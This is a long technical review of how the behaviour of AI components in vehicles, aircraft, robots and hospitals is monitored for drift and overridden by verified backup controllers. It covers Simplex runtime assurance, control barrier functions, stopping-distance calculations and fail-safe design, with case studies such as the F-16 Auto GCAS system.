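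Amoukou and colleagues simulated harmful shifts in four datasets. The method detected 83 per cent of them, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, 2 per cent of its alarms were false, but it detected 48 per cent of the harmful shifts. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the shifts the method missed may have been trivial. Averaging the predicted errors without the two thresholds detected 1 per cent of the harmful shifts.

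### Evidence from hospitals

Medicine has the most detailed records of drift in practice. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) reported an early natural experiment in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Using 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020, they tracked the AUROC of a model that looked for 14 findings. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When COVID-19 arrived, the AUROC hardly moved, but an MMD test on image features and model outputs detected the change in the data after a delay.

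Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift, but the stable AUROC does not show that the model coped with the pandemic. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it could not lower the score. The researchers also did not correct for repeated tests, so chance could explain some of the low p-values.

Their simulated shifts show how much data such a test needs. With samples of 500 X-rays, the p-value never fell below 0.1 as they added more male patients. With 4,000 it fell below 0.05, but only once extra men made up 40 per cent of the new sample. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The researchers also warn that labelling a fixed mix of patients can hide a rise in errors. If a model is wrong on 5 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, reviewers who always check 90 men and 10 women will measure an error rate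 of 6.5 per cent. They will still measure 6.5 per cent after women become 90 per cent of the patients and the true rate reaches 18.5 per cent. An input test can detect the change in patients, so that reviewers know to change the sample.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed that a detectable shift can be harmless. A chest X-ray classifier's last layer combines 1,024 features into 18 outputs, which means many changes to the features cancel out. The researchers made six such changes, which altered the outputs by less than one part in a trillion. A monitor on the features raised an alarm every time, but a monitor on the outputs never did.

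They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise, and tested two classifiers. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases and the output monitor in 52 per cent. Neither figure measures how often the classifier got worse. The change in average predicted probability was the best indicator of deterioration in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. A feature monitor was the best indicator of deterioration in AUROC. Engineers therefore have to decide which kind of deterioration matters before they choose a monitor. Both classifiers had missed the researchers' preset quality standard, but the harmless changes had the same effect on the monitors of two better classifiers.

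*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether drift alarms could tell hospitals when to update a model. The researchers used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate a model that predicts death within two weeks, and applied an MMD test to its outputs over a moving 14-day window. The test detected a shift in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 wave, but found none when the researchers compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data. It also responded when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. Updating the model after alarms worked better than updating it at fixed intervals.

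Subasri and colleagues report that alarm-triggered updates raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. That gain is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, but the paper gives scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups it discusses. The experiment supports updating in response to drift, but not a benefit of that size.

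Kopanitsa's systems were in real clinical use, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study. The table compares AUROC with the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Each cell gives the value at validation, in the first six months of use, and later:

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
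| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUROC barely changed in the first six months while calibration clearly worsened. By the later period, patients with a predicted risk of 80 per cent in system A had a true risk of roughly 65 per cent, and those with a predicted risk of 5 per cent had a true risk of about 8 per cent. Such errors matter when a fixed risk level triggers an alert. System D fits this pattern less well because its AUROC fell noticeably from the start. A hospital should therefore track both AUROC and calibration.

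Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patient demographics. This finding comes from four systems at one organisation and does not prove that missing data caused the decline. But software can count empty fields and late results without waiting for outcomes, and a vehicle operator could count dropped camera frames and late sensor messages in the same way.

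Some tools merge several signals into one drift score. CheXstray, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, combines scanner metadata, predicted probabilities and image features. A single score is easy to plot, but engineers have to examine the signals separately to find the cause of a change. Many hospitals do not yet use such tools. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1 per cent of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection.

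### Combining past, present and predicted behaviour

A well-designed machine can usually survive one wrong output, but if an AI component keeps failing, its failure may coincide with another fault. For this reason, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* for combining three time windows in one onboard monitor. The present-time check catches an output that is outside its limits now. The near-past check looks for patterns, such as an output that has started to oscillate within its limits. The near-future check extends the current trend and warns if the output will soon cross a limit. Sharifi and colleagues' forecasting monitor for the taxiing aircraft is a learned version of the near-future check.

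Kaakai and Raffi add a separate offline function that collects operating data, checks for long-term drift and adjusts the onboard monitor. This connects the two time scales, but it needs a safeguard because, if the software recalculates the normal range from drifting data, the monitor will gradually stop detecting the drift.

The experiment covered only the present-time check, on a model that inspects photographs of car welds for Renault. An independent laboratory ran the check on 11,000 images, some of which had been made too dark, too bright or blurred. The check caught between 90 and 100 per cent of the images with medium or strong disturbances, depending on the type of disturbance. However, 21 to 32 per cent of its alarms were for images with little or no disturbance. The other two checks were still in development, so the experiment does not show that combining time windows detects more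 failures.

Trends can also help engineers plan months ahead. If a component's error rate has risen steadily from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent in six months and the limit is 3 per cent, they have about four months to prepare a replacement. Such a forecast fails if the model ages in the explosive pattern.

### Keeping a separate record for each situation

An overall error rate can hide a component's worst conditions. *CUBICS*, a method published in August 2026, divides the ODD into situations such as "rainy night" and keeps a separate estimate for each. If a component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, and the engineers begin with no preference either way, the estimated probability of success is

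(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The method also calculates an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The component can run in shadow mode, producing outputs without controlling anything, while its developers check its answers.

The CUBICS team applied this to a pedestrian detector, YOLOv12, and a public collection of driving images. The detector found 65 per cent of the people in the images overall, 65 per cent on clear days and 58 per cent on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which gives an estimate of 25 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 44 per cent. The overall average, based on 24,650 people, looks precise, but engineers can learn almost nothing from it about performance in fog. They could use the separate estimates to restrict operation or to decide where to collect more data.

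When the machine cannot tell which situation it is in, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to their current estimated probabilities. If clear weather is rated 80 per cent likely and fog 20 per cent, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather record and 0.2 to the fog record. This rule ignores the fact that the failure is itself evidence about the weather. If the detector fails in 5 per cent of clear cases and 50 per cent of foggy ones, Bayes' rule makes fog 71 per cent likely after a failure. The 80 to 20 split therefore makes the detector look less reliable in clear weather, and more reliable in fog, than it is.

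Wrong labels have a similar effect. If somebody labelled 22 ordinary clear-day cases as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that situation would rise from 25 to about 44 per cent. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three levels each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data.

CUBICS is also slow to register drift, because it assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never discounts old evidence. Its clear-day record contains 4,242 cases. If the detector's success rate there dropped from 65 to 50 per cent, the estimate would still be 62 per cent after another 1,000 cases. A CUSUM for each situation would react much sooner. Engineers could also multiply the old counts by 0.999 whenever a new case arrives, limiting the memory to roughly the last 1,000 cases. If each new case reduced the counts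 for every situation, a long spell of clear weather would erase the little evidence from fog. Reducing only the counts for the new case's own situation would avoid this, but outdated fog results could then remain in the estimate for years.

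## Switching control to a trusted backup in time

An alarm from a fast monitor is useful only if something else can take over the machine in time. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the inventors of Simplex wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. In both cases an unproven program controls a real machine, which is also the situation with an AI component.

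### Primary, monitor, backup and switch

Simplex has four parts. The primary controller is capable but unproven. It may be a neural network, or ordinary software that acts on an AI component's output. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. The monitor watches the machine's state and the primary's commands, and the switch determines whose command reaches the brakes and steering. They repeat the same cycle many times a second:

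1. The primary proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
2. The backup computes its own command, such as braking fully.
3. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by the next check if it carried out the primary's command.
4. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the switch passes on the primary's command. Otherwise it passes on the backup's.

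*On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. The backup does not have to do the primary controller's job, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as separating capability from authority. The shuttle's backup can be a program that only brakes to a standstill, although in some places stopping is the wrong goal.

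Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can retrain or replace the primary without repeating the proof of safety, because the proof does not depend on how the primary works. That makes Simplex attractive for a component that drifts. Hobbs and colleagues add that the approach should increase confidence in a machine, but that engineers still need some confidence in the primary itself.

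### Why a safe present state is not enough

In the earlier example, a child steps out 3 metres ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle has not hit anything yet, but no backup could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the machine is in V, the set of recoverable states. A state is recoverable here if this particular backup can avoid harm indefinitely from it.

Let s be the current state, u the primary's command, and w any disturbance, such as a gust or a slippery patch. F(s, u, w) is the state at the next check. The switch may pass on u only if

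F(s, u, w) ∈ V for every possible w.

If the condition fails, the backup takes over in the current state s, which is still in V because the previous check established that it would be. The machine therefore never leaves V, whatever the primary proposes. This holds only if the machine starts in V, the prediction covers everything that can happen between two checks, and the backup works as its designers proved.

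In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues checked this argument with a theorem prover, software that verifies every step of a proof. They treated the AI controller as a black box with a few known limits, such as a top speed. Such a proof covers only the mathematical model of the machine, so its guarantee can still fail if the brakes are worn or the road is unexpectedly icy.

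### How half a second becomes five metres

For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, the condition becomes a distance. If v is the speed, τ the total delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration, the vehicle needs

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
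| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5.0 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 5.6 m |

Halving the speed cuts the total stopping distance to about a third, so slowing down early makes a later switch much easier. If the distance is fixed, the formula gives a speed limit. A shuttle that can see 17.5 metres ahead may travel at up to 10 metres per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds, but only up to about 7.3 metres per second with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

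The delay is a sum of four parts:

τ = τ(sensing) + τ(detection) + τ(decision) + τ(actuation).

Sensing time runs from an event to the arrival of its image or measurement. Detection time is how long the monitor takes to recognise a problem, including any wait for further readings. Decision time covers checking the switching condition and selecting the backup, and actuation time lasts until the brakes take effect.

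Once engineers have chosen the hardware, they have the least control over the first and last parts of the delay. On a remotely driven vehicle, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) attributes about 120 milliseconds to the camera and 270 to the steering and its control loop. If a shuttle's brakes were as slow as that steering, a budget of 500 milliseconds would leave 110 for detection and decision. Yang and Wang's monitor, which raises an alarm at the third poor frame, would use 100 of those 110 milliseconds at 20 frames per second. The shuttle's fog monitor can wait three seconds because fog usually thickens gradually. If the hazard were a pedestrian, the same wait at 10 metres per second would add 30 metres to the stopping distance.

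Software delays are easy to underestimate. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested large driving models on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. One model, DriveVA, took a median of 1.50 seconds from the newest camera frame to a finished plan. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time. Another model, ReCogDrive, met the deadline when the engineers timed only its computation, but missed it by 4 milliseconds when they included getting data in and out. A backup can react sooner than a primary model like these only if the monitor does not have to wait for the primary's output.

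A human backup is also slow. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) cites typical reaction times of 600 to 700 milliseconds for drivers, compared with 277 milliseconds measured for the whole software chain of an autonomous racing car.

In the stopping formula, an extra 50 milliseconds of delay adds half a metre to the stopping distance at 10 metres per second. The effect can be much more abrupt when the vehicle must keep steering. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collision rates in driving simulations of 0 to 25 per cent with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, and 83 to 100 per cent with 200 milliseconds. Engineers therefore have to test the effect of delay with the whole vehicle in motion, as well as calculate it.

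The interval between checks also adds to the delay, because a danger can arise just after a check. Slagel and colleagues consider a drone that must stay at least D metres behind another. Suppose the follower can be up to 10 metres per second faster than the leader, the backup slows it at 4 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every half second. The follower could close the gap by 5 metres before the next check and by another 12.5 while slowing, so the monitor should switch when the gap is D + 17.5 metres. The paper's printed formula gives D + 12, and it wrongly allows a smaller gap when checks are less frequent. The machine-checked proof may not contain this mistake, but an engineer who copied the printed formula would build an unsafe monitor.

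### Predicting everywhere the machine could go

A vehicle that steers among obstacles has no single stopping distance. Instead, the monitor can run a reachability analysis while the vehicle is moving, to find the set R of states it could enter within a time T:

R = {ψ(s₀, u, t) : s₀ ∈ S₀, u ∈ U, 0 ≤ t ≤ T}.

Here ψ(s₀, u, t) is the state at time t after starting from s₀ under command u. S₀ contains all the starting states consistent with the measurements, and U contains all the commands under consideration. The monitor accepts a command if R does not overlap the set of unsafe states.

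An exact calculation is usually impossible, so the software encloses R in a chain of slightly oversized boxes. This can cause false alarms, but it does not hide a collision that the model predicts. Musau and colleagues ran this calculation on a one-tenth-scale model car that makes a new decision every 50 milliseconds, and they allowed 25 milliseconds for the calculation. The software starts with coarse boxes and, if time remains, repeats the calculation with steps half as long. It looks one second ahead, based on how long the car takes to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second.

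The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. Of these, 53 happened at the highest speed with networks trained to imitate a driver, and a longer look-ahead eliminated these 53 in later tests. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but those runs mainly tested the backup, because the learned controllers steered for only 9 to 26 per cent of the time on average. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so the monitor kept predicting contact with a wall.

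The monitor predicted what would happen if the car held the primary's current command for a second, whereas the Simplex condition is that the backup could still recover at the next check. The researchers also did not verify the backup, a program that steers towards gaps between obstacles. They acknowledge that the car could therefore enter a state in which every path leads to a collision.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

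A Simplex switch accepts or rejects the primary's whole command. A safety filter changes the command as little as safety requires. It needs a function h(s) that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. If some available command can always satisfy the following condition, h is a control barrier function:

ḣ(s, u) ≥ −γh(s).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under command u, and γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. Under this condition, h can shrink quickly when it is large but cannot shrink at all at the edge. In each cycle, the filter searches the commands that meet this condition for the one closest to the primary's.

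For a vehicle at speed v and distance d from an obstacle, with maximum braking a and no delay, h = d − v²/(2a) is the distance left after full braking. The condition limits the vehicle's acceleration to at most a(γh/v − 1). At 10 metres per second, with a = 4 metres per second squared and γ = 0.5 per second, the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate when h is 20 metres. When h is 10 metres it must brake at 2 metres per second squared, and when h is zero it must brake fully. A Simplex switch would let the vehicle hold its speed until h was almost zero, then brake fully. A larger γ makes the filter behave more like a switch. With γ = 2 per second, the filter would not require a vehicle at this speed to slow down until h was less than 5 metres.

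Gradual braking is more comfortable for passengers and causes less wear, but Hobbs and colleagues note that filtering takes more computing and that a suitable h is difficult to find for complex machines. Constraints can also conflict, as when a car must brake for a pedestrian and avoid being hit from behind. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined whether a filtered neural network could meet US military airworthiness rules. They found that the safety argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. For example, a filter that prevents collisions with a vehicle ahead would not stop a car from driving through a red light.

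### When nobody can prove the backup

Engineers can prove that a brake stops a shuttle, but it is much harder to prove that a collision-avoidance program will keep a dozen aircraft apart. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture that replaces this proof with a check during operation.

In each cycle, the backup proposes a plan that starts with the primary's next command and ends with something the machine can keep doing forever, such as standing still. A trusted checker then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the machine carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the plan it stored earlier. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller proposes, provided it starts with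 a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one.

Black-box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 53 metres of each other, while black-box Simplex kept them at least 488 metres apart. The required separation was 457 metres. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on unnecessarily wide detours that kept them 1,628 metres apart. Black-box Simplex kept them 488 metres apart and so interfered less with their planned routes.

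Engineers no longer have to trust the backup, but they do have to trust the checker's model of the machine and have enough computing power to run the checks. For seven simple robots, a check that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran at about 55 times real time per aircraft, so simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. The system chooses a new command every two seconds, so without more processors it would often have to fall back on stored plans.

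### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the primary stays off until a person re-enables it, so a splash of spray could end the shuttle's journey. But if the primary returned as soon as the switching condition allowed, it might steer straight back to the boundary, and the backup would have to take over again a moment later. This rapid switching, called chatter, jolts passengers and wears out actuators even if each command is safe.

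The remedy is hysteresis, which means requiring a larger margin to give control back than to take it away. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use it in a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the backup takes over when the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The primary gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Between the two distances, the current controller stays in charge. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five control steps at full speed.

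Musau and colleagues use time instead of distance, returning control to the primary after it has proposed safe commands for 25 cycles in a row (1.25 seconds). Both rules reduce chatter but also reduce availability somewhat. Neither weakens the safety guarantee as long as the switching condition still holds when the primary returns.

Hysteresis does not help if the primary repeats the same mistake whenever it regains control. Neural Simplex therefore retrains the primary while the backup is driving. The network keeps proposing commands that the system does not execute, and the training software penalises those that would have been unrecoverable. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points. With retraining, the number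 of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

The improvement was not steady, and after the first 20,000 updates more runs ended without reaching the target in time than before retraining. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout, so the network may partly have learned that particular course. Phan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simulated insulin pump, whose backup can only switch the pump off because an excessive dose cannot be undone. The network, which they had deliberately undertrained, reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

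In another experiment, Phan and colleagues replaced each unsafe command with the backup's safe one and let the network learn from the replacement instead of from a penalty. The resulting controllers proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, while controllers that learned from penalties never did. If the backup always corrects a network's mistakes before the network can learn from them, the network may come to depend on the backup.

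As with other online learning, the network in control is no longer the one that was tested before release. The monitor still enforces its safety rule, but performance could get worse in ways the rule does not cover. A more cautious operator could collect the same training examples, retrain a copy of the network and test it before release.

### A badly trained network on a runway

Engineers have demonstrated Simplex with a neural network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft. Collins Aerospace developed the system with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the network estimates the position of the runway's centreline from camera images, while three monitors estimate the aircraft's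 distance from that line by other means.

The preferred monitor estimates position by adding up velocity readings from satellite navigation. Small errors accumulate, so a second monitor, which finds the painted line with conventional image processing, resets the estimate. If neither is available, a third monitor uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. The software uses the estimate with the highest confidence to predict where the aircraft would stop, then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The system also uses an OOD check on the network's input to recover after a temporary slowdown or halt.

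The team deliberately used badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another had learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism can work, but Cofer presents examples rather than failure rates, so they don't show how reliable it is. Real drift may also produce smaller, less noticeable errors than these networks did.

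*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that Collins and Boeing later used a similar design to avoid collisions between aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup each plan an escape route, and the runtime assurance software predicts the outcome of both and selects one. The tests included an intentionally defective network. The other aircraft broadcast its position by radio, so the system did not have to recognise it in a camera image.

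### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

The best operational record of this architecture comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, which guards against errors by the pilot, who is the primary controller. The system uses navigation data and a digital terrain map to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path would come too close to the ground, it immediately carries out the manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity.

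In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third radio call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The U.S. Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

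The developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. Pilots would rarely consider an intervention after that limit a nuisance. The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling. It does the same if a supporting part has failed, because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

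According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. That figure is an estimate, and the count of saves excludes crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups. The saves are still strong evidence that a monitor can take control from an unreliable primary at the last moment and then give it back.

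The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides little evidence about monitoring AI, because it does not have to judge whether a neural network has interpreted an image correctly. It has the aircraft's position, a map of the terrain, and a well-tested manoeuvre for avoiding the ground. Few AI components work under such favourable conditions.

### When the monitor relies on the same faulty estimate

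The main objection to Simplex for AI is that perception lacks a simple, trusted backup. A braking program is simpler than a driving network, but nobody has a simple program that finds pedestrians as well as a neural network does. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) write in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that checking whether an output lies within a plausible range may not be enough to show that it is safe, and that each further check makes the monitor harder to verify. They also found little evidence that an AI perception system can diagnose its own errors, so it may fail to trigger the backup when needed.

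The switching condition also assumes that the monitor knows the true state s. In practice, the monitor has only an estimate, which may come from the very component it monitors. Suppose the shuttle's camera has tilted by half a degree, as in the earlier calibration example. At 10 metres per second, the shuttle has to react by the time a pedestrian is 17.5 metres away, but the software calculates 17.5 metres when the true distance is about 15.9. The backup brakes fully and the shuttle still hits the person at about 13 km/h, even though the monitor, switch and backup all worked as designed.

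Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring the condition to hold for every true state that could have produced the estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this before deployment by calculating whether a controller stays safe under the worst perception error within a given range. During operation, this can cause frequent interventions. In a simulated pursuit in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), a filter that allowed for estimation errors intervened in 91 to 100 per cent of runs. The pursuer always made the most dangerous turn, so ordinary traffic should require fewer interventions.

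*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports a smaller loss of performance for cars that use a camera to follow another vehicle. Its method calculates in advance the range of true states that could have produced each estimate, then chooses the car's commands as if a risky state in that range were the true one. The method preserved safety in 73 per cent of 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe, and those journeys took 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the other 27 per cent, the calculated range did not fully match the detector's errors. Drift could cause more such failures, because a range calculated before release may be too narrow a year later.

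A filter can also widen its margin when the perception system reports more uncertainty. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that the margin will be too small if the system underestimates its uncertainty on an unfamiliar input. Another approach is to cross-check several measurements. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, where receivers use surplus satellites to find a signal that is inconsistent with the rest. Cross-checking works less well if all the measurements come from one network, since they can all be wrong at once. Bansal and colleagues therefore favour different algorithms or types of sensor over several copies of a learned component.

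The objection is thus strongest where only the AI component can recognise the hazard, and much weaker where another instrument can measure the quantity that matters for safety, as satellite navigation did on the runway. The backup may not need to recognise anything if it can act on information from a moment earlier. The contingency-planning review describes an "Eyes-Closed Safety Kernel", which, when vision fails, switches to a fallback that uses only inertial sensors. These track the vehicle's own movement but cannot detect a pedestrian. If the shuttle loses its camera at 10 metres per second, it can still stop safely within the 17.5 metres of road it last confirmed as clear, provided that nobody has stepped into that stretch since.

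## Safe states, slow modes and the cases where stopping is dangerous

Whether stopping is safe depends partly on where the vehicle stops. A shuttle that loses its camera and brakes to a standstill is safe in a bay on the hospital campus but not on a railway crossing, even though its brakes and software are in the same condition in both places.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a safe state when something fails. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a failure, because stopping at once would be dangerous.

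If a fail-passive autopilot develops a fault during an automatic landing, it disconnects and leaves the aircraft flying steadily, and the pilot has to take over. A fail-operational autopilot can complete the landing even if a single fault occurs close to the ground. Airlines need a fail-operational autopilot for landings in dense fog, when the pilot may see too little of the runway to land by hand.

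The design a machine needs depends mainly on how long it takes to reach a safe state. A parked delivery robot is already in one and only has to keep its brakes on. A twin-engined airliner over an ocean may be three hours from the nearest runway. If a backup fails at a constant rate of λ per second, the probability that it fails during the T seconds before the machine is safe is roughly λT. A robot arm that stops in 0.3 seconds needs its backup for only that long, while the airliner needs one for 10,800 seconds. For the same risk, the airliner's backup must have a failure rate 36,000 times lower. Designers usually achieve this with several independent channels, but extra copies of one learned model are not independent.

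Like aircraft, some machines on the ground cannot always stop safely at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, at least until it has crouched or sat down. If it loses power while standing, it falls over, possibly onto somebody. If a robot arm has pinned a worker against a table and then locks its brakes, the worker stays pinned. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting the power at once, braking under control before cutting it, and braking while leaving the power on.

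### A ladder of responses

Engineers have many options between full operation and a standstill. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, used software that ranked faults in five degraded states, according to an investigation it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Response | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | A satellite-navigation receiver excludes a satellite that disagrees with the rest | Enough other satellites |
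| Hold the last good value | An Airbus A330 briefly reuses an earlier reading when a sensor's value jumps | A quantity that changes slowly |
| Cut speed or authority | An industrial robot slows as a person approaches | A reliable measurement of distance |
| Hand over to a person | A car with automated lane-keeping gives its driver 10 seconds to take over | A driver who is able to respond |
| Run a backup function | A Cruise car that has partly lost its main driving system steers to a stop with a secondary one | A backup without the same fault |
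| Stop in place | A Cruise car that has lost its main driving system entirely brakes in its lane | A place where standing is tolerable |
| Move to a safer place and stop | A Cruise car with a less serious fault pulls over and parks | Working perception and steering |

Even a response as mild as holding an earlier value can cause harm. On 7 October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers were designed to ignore a spike by holding an earlier value for 1.2 seconds and then to accept the current reading. Two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers accepted the second as real and pitched the nose down. The sudden dive injured more than 100 people. Holding a value is safe only while the true value cannot have moved far, and the software also needs a sound rule for when to stop holding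 it.

Cruise's ranking is based on what the car can still do. With a tolerable fault, the car finishes its trip under stricter limits. With a more serious one, it pulls over. It stops in its lane only when it has lost its main driving system completely, so the most impaired cars end up in the worst places. The ranking does not account for how dangerous it would be to move. A car in perfect working order may still have to stay where it is, for instance because somebody is lying underneath it.

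### What slowing down buys and what it costs

Besides giving a machine more time to respond, slowing down reduces the harm if the response comes too late. Suppose a person steps out at a distance d from a vehicle with speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, as in the stopping-distance formula. If the vehicle cannot stop in time, it hits the person at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(d − vτ)).

With the shuttle's half-second delay and braking of 4 metres per second squared, a person 10 metres ahead gives these results:

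| Initial speed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | Hits the person at 28 km/h |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the person at 9 km/h |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | Stops more than 4 metres short |

Cutting the initial speed by a quarter removes about 90 per cent of the energy at impact. A modest slowdown can therefore be worthwhile even when monitoring has not confirmed a problem.

Factories use the same reasoning in speed and separation monitoring, which lets a robot and a person share a space without a fence. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 requires the robot to keep at least this distance from a person:

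S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

v_h is the person's walking speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the time the safety system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

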